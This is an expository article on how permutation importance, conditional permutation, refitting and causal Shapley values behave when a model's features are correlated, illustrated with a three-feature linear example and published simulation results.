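# Permutation importance, stability selection and causal Shapley values for models with correlated features

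## What does it mean to explain a fitted model whose features are correlated?

Permutation importance, stability selection and causal Shapley values are statistical methods for finding which input variables matter in a predictive model. They are useful because many modern models, such as a forest of several hundred decision trees, predict well but contain no short, readable formula. Permutation importance measures how much worse a model's predictions get when one input's values are shuffled. Stability selection reruns a procedure for picking variables on many random halves of the data and counts how often it picks each one. Causal Shapley values divide a single prediction among the inputs, using a diagram of which inputs cause which. In most real data the inputs are correlated, meaning that one input partly predicts another, and this makes all three methods harder to interpret.

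Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will default. It has a table of past loans, with a row for each loan and a column for each *feature*, such as the borrower's age, the amount requested or the number of open bank accounts. Another column records the outcome. A training procedure uses the table to produce a prediction function, the *fitted model*. The fitted model doesn't change after training, and the bank can feed it any combination of feature values, including combinations that no borrower has ever had. Its *prediction error* is the average penalty for the gap between its predictions and the outcomes. For numerical outcomes, the usual penalty is the square of the gap.

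A *global* score gives each feature one number for the whole model, and a *local* score gives it one for a single prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes local scores as contributions that add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction. If the bank's model puts one applicant's risk of default at 30% and the average applicant's at 12%, a local explanation divides the 18 percentage points among the features. A past bankruptcy may account for nearly all of that applicant's 18 points and still have a small global score, because few applicants have a past bankruptcy.

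### The model, the training procedure and the world

The question "Which features matter?" is incomplete until we say what they matter to. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software package for feature importance, distinguishes three targets: one fitted model, the learning procedure that produced it, and the real-world process that generated the data.

An applicant whom the bank has refused wants to know what produced the fitted model's output for them, and what would have to change to get a different one. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) use this case in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* to argue for explanations that are "true to the model". Such explanations give no credit to a feature that the model ignores, even if it would have predicted default well.

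An explanation of the training procedure, unlike an explanation of one fitted model, has to cover all the models that the procedure might return. If the bank had drawn another sample of loans, the same procedure would have returned a somewhat different function, and correlated features can make the difference large. Suppose the table lists both monthly salary and yearly income. Because they carry nearly the same information, training can put the weight on either one while the predictions hardly change. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, point out that two analysts can therefore end up with about equally accurate models that rely on entirely different information, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) defines the explanation of the procedure as the average of the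 explanations for every model that the learning process could generate. In practice, analysts estimate that average by retraining on resampled data, which takes much more computation than explaining one model.

An explanation can also be meant to describe the world. Chen and colleagues give the example of a biologist who fits a model to gene activity in leukemia patients to find the genes that determine the response to a drug. The biologist has no particular interest in this model, since many others would have fitted equally well. A gene deserves a follow-up experiment even if the model happened to use its correlated neighbor instead, so an explanation that is "true to the data" should spread credit over both. But as Burk and colleagues note, nobody can inspect the true prediction function, so analysts use the strongest model they can build in its place.

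Asking whether a feature matters in the world can also mean several things. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines several ways for a feature to be irrelevant and shows that, when features depend on each other, a feature can be irrelevant in one sense but not in another. For example, a barometer's reading helps predict storms, but it adds nothing for a forecaster who already knows the air pressure, and moving the needle by hand doesn't cause a storm. The barometer is therefore relevant in the sense of statistical association but irrelevant in the conditional and causal senses.

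Permutation importance describes a fitted model. Stability selection describes a selection procedure, although people mostly run it in the hope of learning something about the world. Causal Shapley values explain a prediction of the fitted model, but they require a causal diagram, which is a claim about the world. They show how setting a feature would change the model's output, not how it would change the real outcome, so a causal Shapley value for income is no evidence that a raise prevents default.

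If the three methods give different results on one data set, it therefore doesn't follow that one of them is broken. Raskutti and colleagues warn against benchmarking methods against each other unless they target the same notion of relevance. They also point out that a score can be stable from sample to sample and still measure the wrong thing.

### Why features correlate

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in a posthumous 1956 book that a correlation between two events, A and B, always has a causal source. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), either A causes B, B causes A, or an earlier third factor causes both. If a third factor causes both, the correlation disappears among cases that are alike in that factor.

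One feature can cause another, as season affects temperature. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) uses these two features as the inputs to a model of daily bike rentals.

A falling barometer and a storm are the textbook example of a shared cause, since a drop in air pressure produces both. Medical data contain many such pairs. *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations* (Liu and Ungar, 2021) discusses systolic and diastolic blood pressure, which move together because both depend on the state of a patient's heart and vessels. Sometimes the causal structure is open to dispute. Heskes and colleagues consider two explanations for the correlation between obesity and sleep apnea. A genetic predisposition may cause both, or, as is more commonly assumed, each may make the other worse.

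Two features can also measure the same quantity. In *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, Altmann imagines a model of heart attack risk that includes a person's weight yesterday and the same person's weight today. This case is worth separating from shared causes, although it could count as one since one body produces both readings, because nobody can change one weight without changing the other. Body mass index is tied even more tightly to height and weight because it is calculated from them. Reichenbach's principle fits these cases badly. The disputed counterexamples that the encyclopedia discusses include overlapping events. For example, a dart that lands in a small circle also lands in the larger circle around it, and neither landing causes the other.

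An analyst usually cannot tell from the data alone which of these stories is true. For example, Heskes and colleagues describe four causal structures for two features (one causes the other, the reverse, a hidden shared cause, and a feedback loop) that all have exactly the same joint distribution.

### Filling in a missing feature

To find out what a feature contributes, an analyst has to compare the model with and without it. But a fitted model needs a value for every feature. The analyst can train a new model without the feature, which means comparing two different models, or keep the fitted model and replace the feature's value with something else. Sarpong and Commey phrase the problem as "What does feature absence mean?" and say it is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based explanation. There are three common ways to replace the value.

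*Marginal replacement* ignores the other features. In the bike rental model, suppose the season is known to be winter and the temperature is missing. Marginal replacement draws temperatures from the whole year, so some winter days get July temperatures. *Conditional replacement* draws from the cases that match what is known, here winter days. *Interventional replacement* draws from the temperatures that would follow if somebody had set the season to winter. These are also winter temperatures, because season causes temperature.

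Conditional and interventional replacement have agreed so far, but they differ when the temperature is known and the season is the missing feature. Suppose the temperature is 13 degrees Celsius. Conditional replacement draws the seasons in which 13 degrees is common, which in a temperate climate means mostly spring and fall. Interventional replacement treats the temperature as if somebody had set it to 13 degrees by heating or cooling the whole city. That would not change the season, so all four seasons remain as likely as before, and the result is the same as with marginal replacement.

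The underlying difference is between observing a value and setting it. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) illustrates it with a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably did not rain, but someone who turns it on can infer neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines intervening on a variable as setting its value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves all other causal processes alone. The change then reaches the variable's effects but not its causes. A randomized drug trial attempts this by using a coin flip to decide who takes the drug, so that education and health insurance, which normally influence who takes it, no longer do.

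Researchers use the word "interventional" in two senses, which has caused confusion. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Changing one of those numbers does not change the others, so if the goal is to explain the algorithm, intervening on an input leaves the distribution of the other inputs unchanged and is the same as marginal replacement. This requires only the causal knowledge that inputs cause outputs, which is beyond dispute. Much software therefore labels marginal replacement "interventional". Heskes and colleagues do not make this distinction. They want an intervention on a feature to also change whatever that feature causes in the world, and they object that marginal replacement gives no credit to a root cause, such as a genetic marker, whose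 influence runs entirely through other features.

Both positions seem reasonable for their own purpose, but each has drawbacks. Marginal replacement creates rows that could not exist. Altmann shows a shuffled table in which a Wednesday counts as a non-working day, and a model's output for such a row is *extrapolation*, a prediction for a combination of values that the training data hardly contain. Liu and Ungar object that doctors have no drug that changes diastolic pressure while holding systolic pressure fixed, so the effect of changing one input alone is of little use to them. Conditional replacement avoids the impossible rows, but it can give credit to a feature that the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one the model does use. Interventional replacement in the sense of Heskes and colleagues requires causal knowledge, which the data alone may not supply. Sarpong and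 Commey note that marginal and conditional replacement agree only when the features are independent.

### The running example

A small invented data set makes these differences concrete. It has three features, X1, X2 and X3, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9. X3 is independent of both. The outcome is

Y = X1 + X2 + X3 + noise,

where the noise has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the features. Model A is the fitted model

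f = x1 + x2 + x3.

Model A has recovered the true relationship exactly. Its average squared error of 1 is all noise, so no other model can do better. This deliberate simplification ensures that any difficulty in explaining model A does not come from its being a bad model.

The case to explain is x = (1, 0.5, 1), for which model A predicts 2.5. The average prediction is 0, so a local explanation divides 2.5 among the three features. The case is ordinary, since X2 lies between about 0.5 and 1.3 roughly two thirds of the time when X1 is 1. A row with X1 at 2 and X2 at −2 would almost never occur, but shuffling can produce such rows.

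The description leaves open why X1 and X2 correlate, and interventional replacement depends on the answer. Suppose that X1 = 1 is known and X2 is missing. The average value that goes into X2's slot is then:

| Why X1 and X2 correlate | Marginal | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 causes X2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| X2 causes X1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

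Model A gives x1 and x3 the same weight, so X1 is exactly as important as X3 if importance means what the function does with its inputs. X1 is much less important than X3 if importance means how badly a newly trained model would predict without the feature, because X2 would supply most of the information in X1. If importance means how much setting a feature changes the prediction, and X1 causes X2, then X1 is more important than X3 because setting it changes the prediction through both X1 and X2.

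## What does permutation importance report when features are correlated?

In model A, permutation importance gives X1 and X3 the same score because the model treats x1 and x3 alike. The correlation between X1 and X2 does not affect this result, and the same is true of linear models in general. In random forests and neural networks, correlation does change the scores, and it can raise or lower them.

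### The algorithm

Leo Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001) introduced permutation importance for the model in its title. A random forest consists of hundreds of decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. The forest averages the trees' predictions or, when the outcome is a category, takes their most common vote. Each tree is trained on a random sample that leaves out about a third of the cases. The analyst can test the tree on these *out-of-bag* cases and so doesn't need separate test data.

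Breiman's procedure scores a feature by shuffling its values among each tree's out-of-bag cases, running those cases through the tree and recording the votes. After doing this for every tree, it takes the most common out-of-bag vote for each case and calculates the error rate. The score is the percentage increase in that rate over the rate with the feature intact.

Fisher and colleagues shuffle the input to the whole model instead of the input to each tree, so their version works for any fitted model. The steps are:

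1. Compute the model's average error on a table of cases.
2. Shuffle one feature's column and leave the outcome and all the other columns alone.
3. Compute the error of the same model, without retraining it, on the altered table.
4. Compare the new error with the original one.
5. Repeat with fresh shuffles and average the results, then restore the column and go on to the next feature.

Shuffling a feature preserves its overall distribution. It breaks the feature's link to the outcome, as intended, but like any marginal replacement, it also breaks the feature's links to all the other features.

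The comparison in step 4 can be a difference or a ratio. Shuffling X1 raises model A's error from 1 to 3, which is a difference of 2 or a ratio of 3. Fisher and colleagues mainly use the ratio. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature. A ratio below 1 is possible if the model has the direction of a relationship wrong, because shuffling the feature then reduces the error. Ratios are hard to compare between models of different accuracy. In simulations by Altmann, a linear model fitted almost perfectly, and its ratios became very large because the original error, which is the denominator, was close to zero.

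The score from a single shuffle is partly random. Fisher and colleagues remove this randomness by combining each case's value of the feature with the remaining columns of every other case. With 2,000 cases that takes almost 4 million predictions per feature, so they also offer a version that needs fewer predictions because it swaps values between two halves of the data. Most software repeats the shuffle instead. An example in *Permutation feature importance*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, shuffles each feature 30 times and gives the top feature a score of 0.204 with a standard deviation of 0.050. That standard deviation measures only the variation between shuffles, not how much the score would change if the analyst retrained the model.

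The table in step 1 can hold the training data or new data. Scikit-learn's documentation recommends new data to find which features help the model generalize. On the training data, a feature can score well because the model used it to fit noise. Fisher and colleagues show that separate data aren't strictly necessary if the sample is large enough for the complexity of the models under consideration. Out-of-bag cases are a compromise, since every case helps to train some trees and to test others.

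### Why correlation drops out of a linear model

Suppose the fitted model is linear,

f(x) = b0 + b1·x1 + … + bp·xp,

and that training chose the coefficients by least squares, meaning that they minimize the average squared error. Shuffling feature j replaces a row's value Xj with a value Xj′ from a random other row. Only one term of the formula changes. If R is the original error Y − f(X), the new error is R + bj(Xj − Xj′). Squaring this and subtracting R² gives the rise in squared error for the row:

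bj²(Xj − Xj′)² + 2·bj·R·(Xj − Xj′)

The second term averages to zero. Least squares leaves errors that have a mean of zero and no correlation with any feature in the model, and Xj′ comes from an unrelated row. In the first term, Xj and Xj′ are independent draws from the same distribution, and the average squared difference between two such draws is twice the variance. Therefore

score of feature j = 2 × bj² × Var(Xj).

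Hooker and Mentch (2019) give this proof for a finite sample in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. The factor of 2 appears because shuffling both removes the right value and inserts a wrong one. Replacing the feature with its mean would raise the error by only half as much.

In model A, all three coefficients and all three variances are 1, and the errors are pure noise, so all three scores are 2. They would be the same whether the correlation between X1 and X2 were 0 or 0.999, because the formula for each feature's score does not include the other features.

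*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) treats this as a failure because it requires a redundant feature's importance to collapse, whereas the permutation score of a model that uses both correlated features need not shrink even as their correlation approaches 1. Whether this is a failure depends on what the score is for. As the correlation approaches 1, a newly trained model could do without X1 with almost no loss of accuracy. Model A cannot, because it adds x1 to its prediction whatever x2 is.

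### Extrapolation inflates scores

Model A's formula is correct everywhere, so it still predicts correctly on a row with X1 at 2 and X2 at −2. A trained model may not be accurate on the unrealistic rows that shuffling creates. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), an expanded version of the 2019 paper, gives the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status makes pregnant men as common as pregnant women. Sarpong and Commey call a model's behavior on such inputs "extrapolation, not interpretation".

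To measure the effect, Hooker and colleagues simulated data for which they knew each feature's correct importance. The outcome is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features x1 to x5 have coefficient 1, x6 has 0, and x7 to x10 have 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Each feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and all are independent except x1 and x2, which have a correlation of either 0 or 0.9. By the formula above, x1 to x5 should each score 0.17, x9 should score 0.24 and x10 should score 0.38, with or without the correlation.

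The researchers drew 2,000 cases, trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear model, and ranked the features by permutation importance. They repeated this 50 times and averaged the ranks. With independent features, all three models gave the right order. With a correlation of 0.9, the linear model still gave the right order, but the forest and the network ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, and often above x9, which has a larger coefficient. Out-of-bag scores for the forest showed the same bias.

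In a variant of the experiment, Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8, so that both should rank below x3, x4 and x5. They varied the correlation and the sample size, which ranged from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, any correlation made x1 and x2 look too important. As the sample grew, this bias disappeared when the correlation was weak but only shrank when it was strong.

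Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, reran the ten-feature test with different software and scored the models on new data. The forest's scores for x1 and x2 were again inflated, but the neural network's stayed close to those for independent features. Their network had an R² (the share of the outcome's variance that a model accounts for) of about 0.99, compared with 0.85 for the forest. Inflation in neural networks seems to depend on the particular network, while the result for forects looks solid. Altmann also found inflation in forests, in a simulation with four equally influential features. Once the correlation between two of them exceeded 0.5, the forest gave those two an average rank of about 1.5 and the other two about 3.5, when all four should have averaged 2.5.

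A simpler experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows how this happens in a forest. The outcome is y = x1 + noise. Feature x2 does not affect y but has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. The researchers trained a forest on 200 cases and repeated this 100 times.

A decision tree with two features divides the plane into rectangles, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each leaf. The training cases lie along the diagonal, where x1 and x2 are both low or both high. Suppose both are 0.9 in one case, and the forest predicts roughly 0.9. If shuffling changes x2 to 0.1, the new point (0.9, 0.1) is in an empty corner of the plane. Every leaf contains training cases, so in each tree the leaf that covers this corner must stretch as far as the diagonal. In some trees it stretches upward to cases in which both features are high, and the prediction stays near 0.9. In other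 trees it stretches sideways to cases in which both are low, and the prediction drops to perhaps 0.2. The right answer is still 0.9, but the forest's average falls well below it, so the error rises and x2 gets a positive score.

The irrelevant feature x2 can gain importance only if some trees split on it. They do, because x2 is a good substitute for x1 and a forest offers each split only a random selection of the features. Hooker and colleagues say this doesn't fully explain why x1 and x2 both gained importance in the ten-feature test, where both matter. They add that two helpful, correlated features produce a stronger joint signal, so trees split on them more often.

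The mechanism is different in neural networks, which have no leaves. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks on the same kind of data and found that their predictions varied much more away from the diagonal than near it. Predictions that are far too high or too low raise the error, so any feature whose shuffling moves cases off the diagonal can look important.

Permutation importance can also mislead for linear models, sometimes more than for flexible ones. Borgonovo and colleagues also fitted a linear regression to the Boston housing data, a standard test set of house values in 506 areas. The regression included products of pairs of features and predicted held-out values better than the forest or the neural network did. Yet shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large lots, raised its squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is only 84, so the shuffled model did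 much worse than guessing the average value every time. When the researchers restricted the shuffle to realistic values, the score fell to 0.72. The forest's scores changed much less on these data. A forest's predictions are averages of outcomes in the training data, so they stay within the range of those outcomes, whereas a product of two features can become very large.

*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) proposes a test for extrapolation in random forests that measures how far each shuffled case lies from the training cases in its leaf. Some distance is normal, so the test adds a column of random numbers before training and uses the distances after shuffling that column as a baseline. In a simulation with 500 cases and two features with a correlation of 0.75, the test gave p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002 for the correlated pair, while the median p-value for each independent feature was well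 above 0.5. In samples of 50 to 150 cases, the test lost its ability to pick out the dependent features as their number grew from 10 to 250.

Foote and Krizanc also compare plain scores with conditional permutation importance, which shuffles a feature only among similar cases, and treat the conditional scores as the truth. One simulation had two groups of three correlated features and two independent features. Plain shuffling ranked the independent features last, and conditional shuffling ranked them first. This comparison is weaker evidence of extrapolation than the leaf distances, because the two kinds of score would also differ for model A, which makes no extrapolation errors.

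### Dilution lowers scores

Correlation can also lower a feature's score because training spreads the model's reliance over several features that carry the same information. This can happen even if the model behaves normally on impossible rows.

In Altmann's example, a forest predicts heart attacks using body weight. If the data include only yesterday's weight, the forest has to use it, and the feature gets a high score. If the analyst adds today's weight, some trees split on one reading and some on the other, since both are equally useful. Shuffling yesterday's weight then changes the predictions of only some trees, so its score falls, although body weight matters as much as before.

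The formula for linear models gives the size of the effect. Suppose that body weight has a coefficient of 1 and a variance of 1, and that the two readings are practically identical. Then the models in this table make practically the same predictions for every real person:

| Coefficient of yesterday's weight | Coefficient of today's weight | Score of yesterday's weight | Score of today's weight |
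|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If the coefficient is split evenly between the two readings, each gets a quarter of the original score, because the score depends on the square of the coefficient. With ten copies, each would score 0.02, and their sum would be a tenth of the original score. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) analyzes two related effects that researchers had observed in forests: a feature's score depends on the size of its correlated group, and a strong predictor in such a group may score no higher than a weaker one outside it.

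An analyst who drops every feature below some importance threshold may discard a whole group of correlated features, however useful they are. The permutation importance documentation for ELI5, a Python tool for explaining models, warns of this.

Dilution and extrapolation are easy to confuse because correlated features cause both, but they happen at different stages. Dilution happens in training, which determines how much the model relies on each feature. The scores in the table are accurate for the three models, but 0.5 is not the importance of body weight itself. Extrapolation happens after training, when the shuffled rows go into the model. Both can affect the same forest, and the analyst sees only their combined effect. In the ten-feature test this was inflation, but x1 and x2 each had their own effect there, so they were not just two copies of one feature.

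Shuffling a feature's values only among similar cases prevents most extrapolation, but *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) argues that this can substantially understate the importance of highly correlated features. The remedy for dilution is to treat the correlated features as a group.

### When plain shuffling answers the right question

Defenders of plain shuffling can reply that extrapolation doesn't make the score wrong. In the experiment with y = x1 + noise, the forest's output does change when x2 changes. Anybody who feeds it the point (0.9, 0.1) will get a bad prediction, and the score of x2 measures how bad such predictions are on average. Janzing and colleagues' argument about explaining an algorithm supports this defense, since changing one number in the input leaves the others unchanged.

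Hooker and colleagues might not disagree. They treat permutation importance as an estimate of the score that the true relationship between features and outcome would get. By that standard, a positive score for x2 is biased, because its true score is zero. They distinguish this aim from a "model audit", in which the analyst takes the fitted model as given and only wants to summarize its behavior. They also accept that shuffling ignores correlation even when the function is known exactly, and that whether this is appropriate depends on the application. The dispute is mostly about which question to ask, much like the choice Chen and colleagues describe between being true to the model and true to the data.

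Shuffling a feature makes most sense as an audit when the correlation between the inputs can break down in practice. Suppose a factory has two thermometers on the same boiler, and a model uses both to predict breakdowns. The readings nearly always agree, so a shuffled row with 20 degrees on one and 80 on the other looks unrealistic. But if one thermometer fails, the model will get rows like that, and the analyst wants to know how much worse its predictions will be. In model A, the squared error would triple if X1 came from a sensor that began to return random readings from its usual range. Fisher and colleagues mention similar uses, such as finding the features that need precise measurement and the situations in which a model may fail.

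Tampering can also make correlated features disagree in a way they never did in the training data. For example, a borrower might overstate their monthly salary on a loan application while the bank gets their yearly income from the tax office. The bank then has good reason to ask how the model responds.

Permutation importance is only a rough guide to what happens when a feature fails. Shuffling simulates one kind of failure, in which the feature takes ordinary values at random. A broken thermometer may instead be stuck at zero, and a dishonest borrower will report whichever salary helps most. In these cases it would be better to test the model on the specific failure. A low permutation score doesn't show that the model is safe from somebody who chooses the input deliberately.

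The argument for plain shuffling is much weaker if the inputs can't vary independently. A person's weight doesn't change by 40 kilograms overnight, so a model's response to such a change has no practical consequences. The score of 220 for ZN in the Boston regression accurately describes the model, but it mostly measures errors on combinations of values that don't occur in the data.

Plain shuffling is also a poor way to decide which features to keep or collect, as Breiman noticed in his original paper. In data on diabetes, variable 2 had the highest score, followed by variable 8 and then variable 6. A forest with variable 2 alone had an error rate of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 reduced it only to 29.4%, because variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2, while adding variable 6 reduced it to 26.4%.

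Extrapolation leads to worse decisions about which features to keep. Some analysts remove the least important feature, retrain the model and repeat until only a few features are left. Hooker and colleagues warn that this can keep a set of strongly correlated features, each of which adds little to the others, and discard better predictors. They trained a random forest to predict hourly bike rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high by out-of-bag shuffling but low when they shuffled it and then retrained the forest, presumably because other features carry much of the same information. An analyst who used the out-of-bag ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which was more useful.

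## What do conditional, grouped and refitted versions change?

When features are correlated, shuffling one at a time gives the model rows that are very unlikely to occur. It can also make near-duplicate features each look less important than the information they share. Most of the proposed alternatives measure something different from plain shuffling. Conditional permutation, which shuffles a feature only among similar cases, and refitting the model without the feature both measure what it adds to the others. Grouped permutation shuffles correlated features together to measure what they contribute as a group.

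### Shuffling among similar cases

*Conditional permutation importance* is plain permutation importance with conditional instead of marginal replacement. In model A, the correlation of 0.9 means that X1 equals 0.9·X2 plus a remainder that is independent of X2 and has variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Conditional shuffling keeps 0.9·X2 and exchanges the remainder for another case's. The prediction therefore changes by the difference between two unrelated remainders, which has variance 2 × 0.19 = 0.38. Model A's squared error rises from 1 to 1.38, so X1 scores 0.38, and by symmetry so does X2. X3 is independent of the other features and keeps its plain score of 2.

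Model A relies on x1 as much as before. The score is lower because X1 varies little among cases with similar values of X2, so the shuffle changes it less. With a correlation of 0.99, the score would be 0.04.

Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, describe conditional scores as more "partial" and plain ones as more "marginal". Their example is a drug company that has developed two screening tests for a disease. If doctors will use only one test, the company should choose the one more strongly associated with the disease. A conditional score suits a different decision, where doctors already use an established test and the company should choose the new test that adds more to it, even if that test is weaker alone.

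### Finding the similar cases

Two cases rarely have exactly the same values in all other features, so every method has to approximate. Carolin Strobl and colleagues proposed the first version in 2008, for random forests. They used the forest's own splits to decide which cases are alike:

1. Test which other features are associated with the feature of interest.
2. In each tree, collect every split point on those features and extend each split across the whole space, which produces a grid of cells.
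3. Shuffle the feature among the out-of-bag cases within each cell and measure the rise in the tree's error.
4. Average over the trees.

This requires no second model, but it works only for forests. Debeer and Strobl found further problems in the standard software. Its association test for two numerical features detected only linear relationships, so it missed a U-shaped one. In large samples, the test selected even features with trivial associations. The software also selected features once for the whole forest, which made the scores unstable. They varied more than plain scores did in 1,000 simulated data sets with 12 independent features. Debeer and Strobl's revision selects features separately for each tree and tests them on the categories that the tree's split points create. The scores became more stable, and the program ran more than ten times faster on a data set of 310 amino acid sequences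 with 105 features.

The user sets a threshold for how clear an association must be before the method holds a feature fixed. At a threshold of 1 the method holds nothing fixed, which is plain shuffling. At 0 it holds everything fixed, and the cells can become so small that a case has hardly any others to swap with. All scores then fall toward zero, whatever the features contribute. Debeer and Strobl recommend computing the scores at several thresholds and comparing the patterns. In their simulations, thresholds below 0.8 made the scores smaller without changing the pattern.

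Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *Model-agnostic Feature Importance and Effects with Dependent Features*, train a separate decision tree to predict the feature of interest from the other features, then shuffle the feature within each leaf. This works for any kind of model, not only forests. The analyst can also read the rules that define the leaves, such as "x2 below 0.5", and compute a score for each subgroup.

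The subgroups remove all of the correlation only if the feature depends on the others in steps. If it depends on them smoothly, some correlation remains inside each subgroup. For example, splitting model A's cases at the median of X2 leaves X2 with a variance of about 0.363 in each half. The variance of X1 in each half is then 0.81 × 0.363 + 0.19 ≈ 0.484, so its score is about 0.97. Four equal groups would lower the score to 0.61, and it would approach 0.38 only as the groups became ever finer. The size of a conditional score therefore depends partly on how finely the analyst divides the data.

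A third approach, which Fisher and colleagues had suggested, uses a learned model of the feature. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, train a random forest to predict the feature from all the others. They subtract each prediction from the actual value to get a residual, shuffle the residuals among the cases, and add them back to the predictions. In the case x = (1, 0.5, 1), the prediction for X1 is 0.45 and the residual is 0.55. If the case receives a residual of −0.2 in the shuffle, its new X1 is 0.25, which is an ordinary value when X2 is 0.5.

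This takes one extra model per feature, but usually a simple one. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, argue that features are often related to each other more simply than to the outcome, for instance if one measuring device produced them all. They prove that shuffling residuals gets closer to sampling from the correct conditional distribution as the feature model improves, provided that the distribution of the residuals doesn't depend on the other features.

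Many real features violate that condition. Borgonovo and colleagues simulated two features between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.95, and some of the new values fell outside that range. For example, a prediction of 0.98 plus a residual of 0.1 gives 1.08. To prevent this, they converted each feature to a normal distribution by rank, shuffled the residuals and converted the result back, so no value could leave the observed range. This restricted shuffle reduced ZN's score to 0.72 in the Boston housing regression. They also tried *knockoffs*, which are synthetic copies of the features that imitate their correlations but carry no extra information about the outcome. With knockoffs, ZN still scored 54. Both methods keep the replacement values realistic, yet one score is 75 times the other, so an analyst should report how the software drew those values. The package by Burk and colleagues offers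 several samplers.

### Retraining without the feature

*Refitting importance*, also called leave-one-covariate-out or LOCO, compares a model trained on all the features with one trained without the feature of interest. The score is the difference between their errors on new data. Both models use only unaltered rows, so unrealistic combinations don't arise, but the method requires an additional training run for every feature. The score estimates how much predictive accuracy the feature adds for this kind of model, rather than describing one fitted model.

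In model A, a model without X1 does best by using X2 as a substitute. Since the average of X1 for a given x2 is 0.9·x2, the best formula is

f = 1.9·x2 + x3.

A model refitted without X1 misses only the part of X1 that X2 can't predict, so its error is 1 + 0.19 and X1 scores 0.19. X2 scores the same. No other feature can replace X3, so leaving it out adds its full variance to the error and it scores 1.

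Each refitting score is exactly half the conditional score. The refitted model uses the average X1 for the given x2 in place of the real X1, which varies around that average with a variance of 0.19. Conditional shuffling replaces the real X1 with a random value that varies independently around the same average, also with a variance of 0.19. The difference between the real and shuffled values therefore has a variance of 0.38.

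Reyero Lobo and colleagues generalize this result. If the analyst draws n replacement values for each case and averages the model's predictions over them before computing the error, the conditional score equals the refitting score times 1 + 1/n. One draw gives the factor of 2, and ten draws would give X1 a score of 0.209. The rule holds for squared error when the model has learned the true relationship. It corrects a theorem by Hooker and colleagues, which stated that the two scores are equal. The factor doesn't change the ranking of the features, but it matters when comparing scores from different programs.

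For real models, refitting scores are often noisier than conditional ones because they compare the errors of two separately trained models, and those errors need not cancel even if the feature is irrelevant. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that a conditional score for an irrelevant feature goes to zero if either the fitted model has learned to ignore the feature or the replacement values come from the right distribution, a property they call "double robustness". For linear models with normally distributed features, ten times as much training data shrinks the false importance of an irrelevant feature about a hundredfold with conditional shuffling, but only about tenfold with refitting. In their simulation with 50 correlated features and a nonlinear outcome, refitting scores for irrelevant features also varied more.

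### Evidence on false positives

Plain shuffling can give importance to an irrelevant feature in a linear model too. Take again the outcome x1 plus noise, with an irrelevant x2 that has a correlation of 0.9 with x1, and let both features have a variance of 1. Training on a limited sample might produce the model 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2, which is nearly as good as the correct one because x2 makes up for most of the missing tenth of x1. Shuffling x2 removes this compensation and raises the error by 0.018, however many test cases the analyst uses. Conditional shuffling preserves the relationship between x1 and x2, so the error doesn't rise.

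Chamma and colleagues proved this result for linear models and tested its consequences with neural networks. In their first experiment, each data set had 300 cases and 100 features in ten blocks of ten, with a correlation of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 within each block. The outcome was a nonlinear function of five features, one from each of the first five blocks. Over 100 runs for each setting, plain and conditional shuffling ranked the features about equally well. At the usual 5% significance level, about 5% of irrelevant features should test as important. Conditional shuffling stayed at that rate, but plain shuffling exceeded it as the correlation rose.

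In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the correlation at 0.8, used 50 features and varied the sample from 100 to 1,000 cases. They generated the outcome in five ways, including a linear formula and one made up only of products of features. Unlike plain shuffling, conditional shuffling kept false positives to the 5% level in all five. Refitting the network without each feature in turn also kept false positives under control in a test with 1,000 cases, but it took far longer.

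The researchers then applied both methods to data from 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. When they predicted age, conditional shuffling rejected 16 of the 66 brain measurements that plain shuffling had identified as important. Chamma and colleagues think the 16 were spurious findings caused by correlation. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because nobody knows which measurements matter. Some of the 16 may carry real information about age that other brain measurements also carry, and conditional shuffling would reject those too. When the researchers kept the real UK Biobank features and simulated the outcome, both methods controlled false positives, since most correlations were low.

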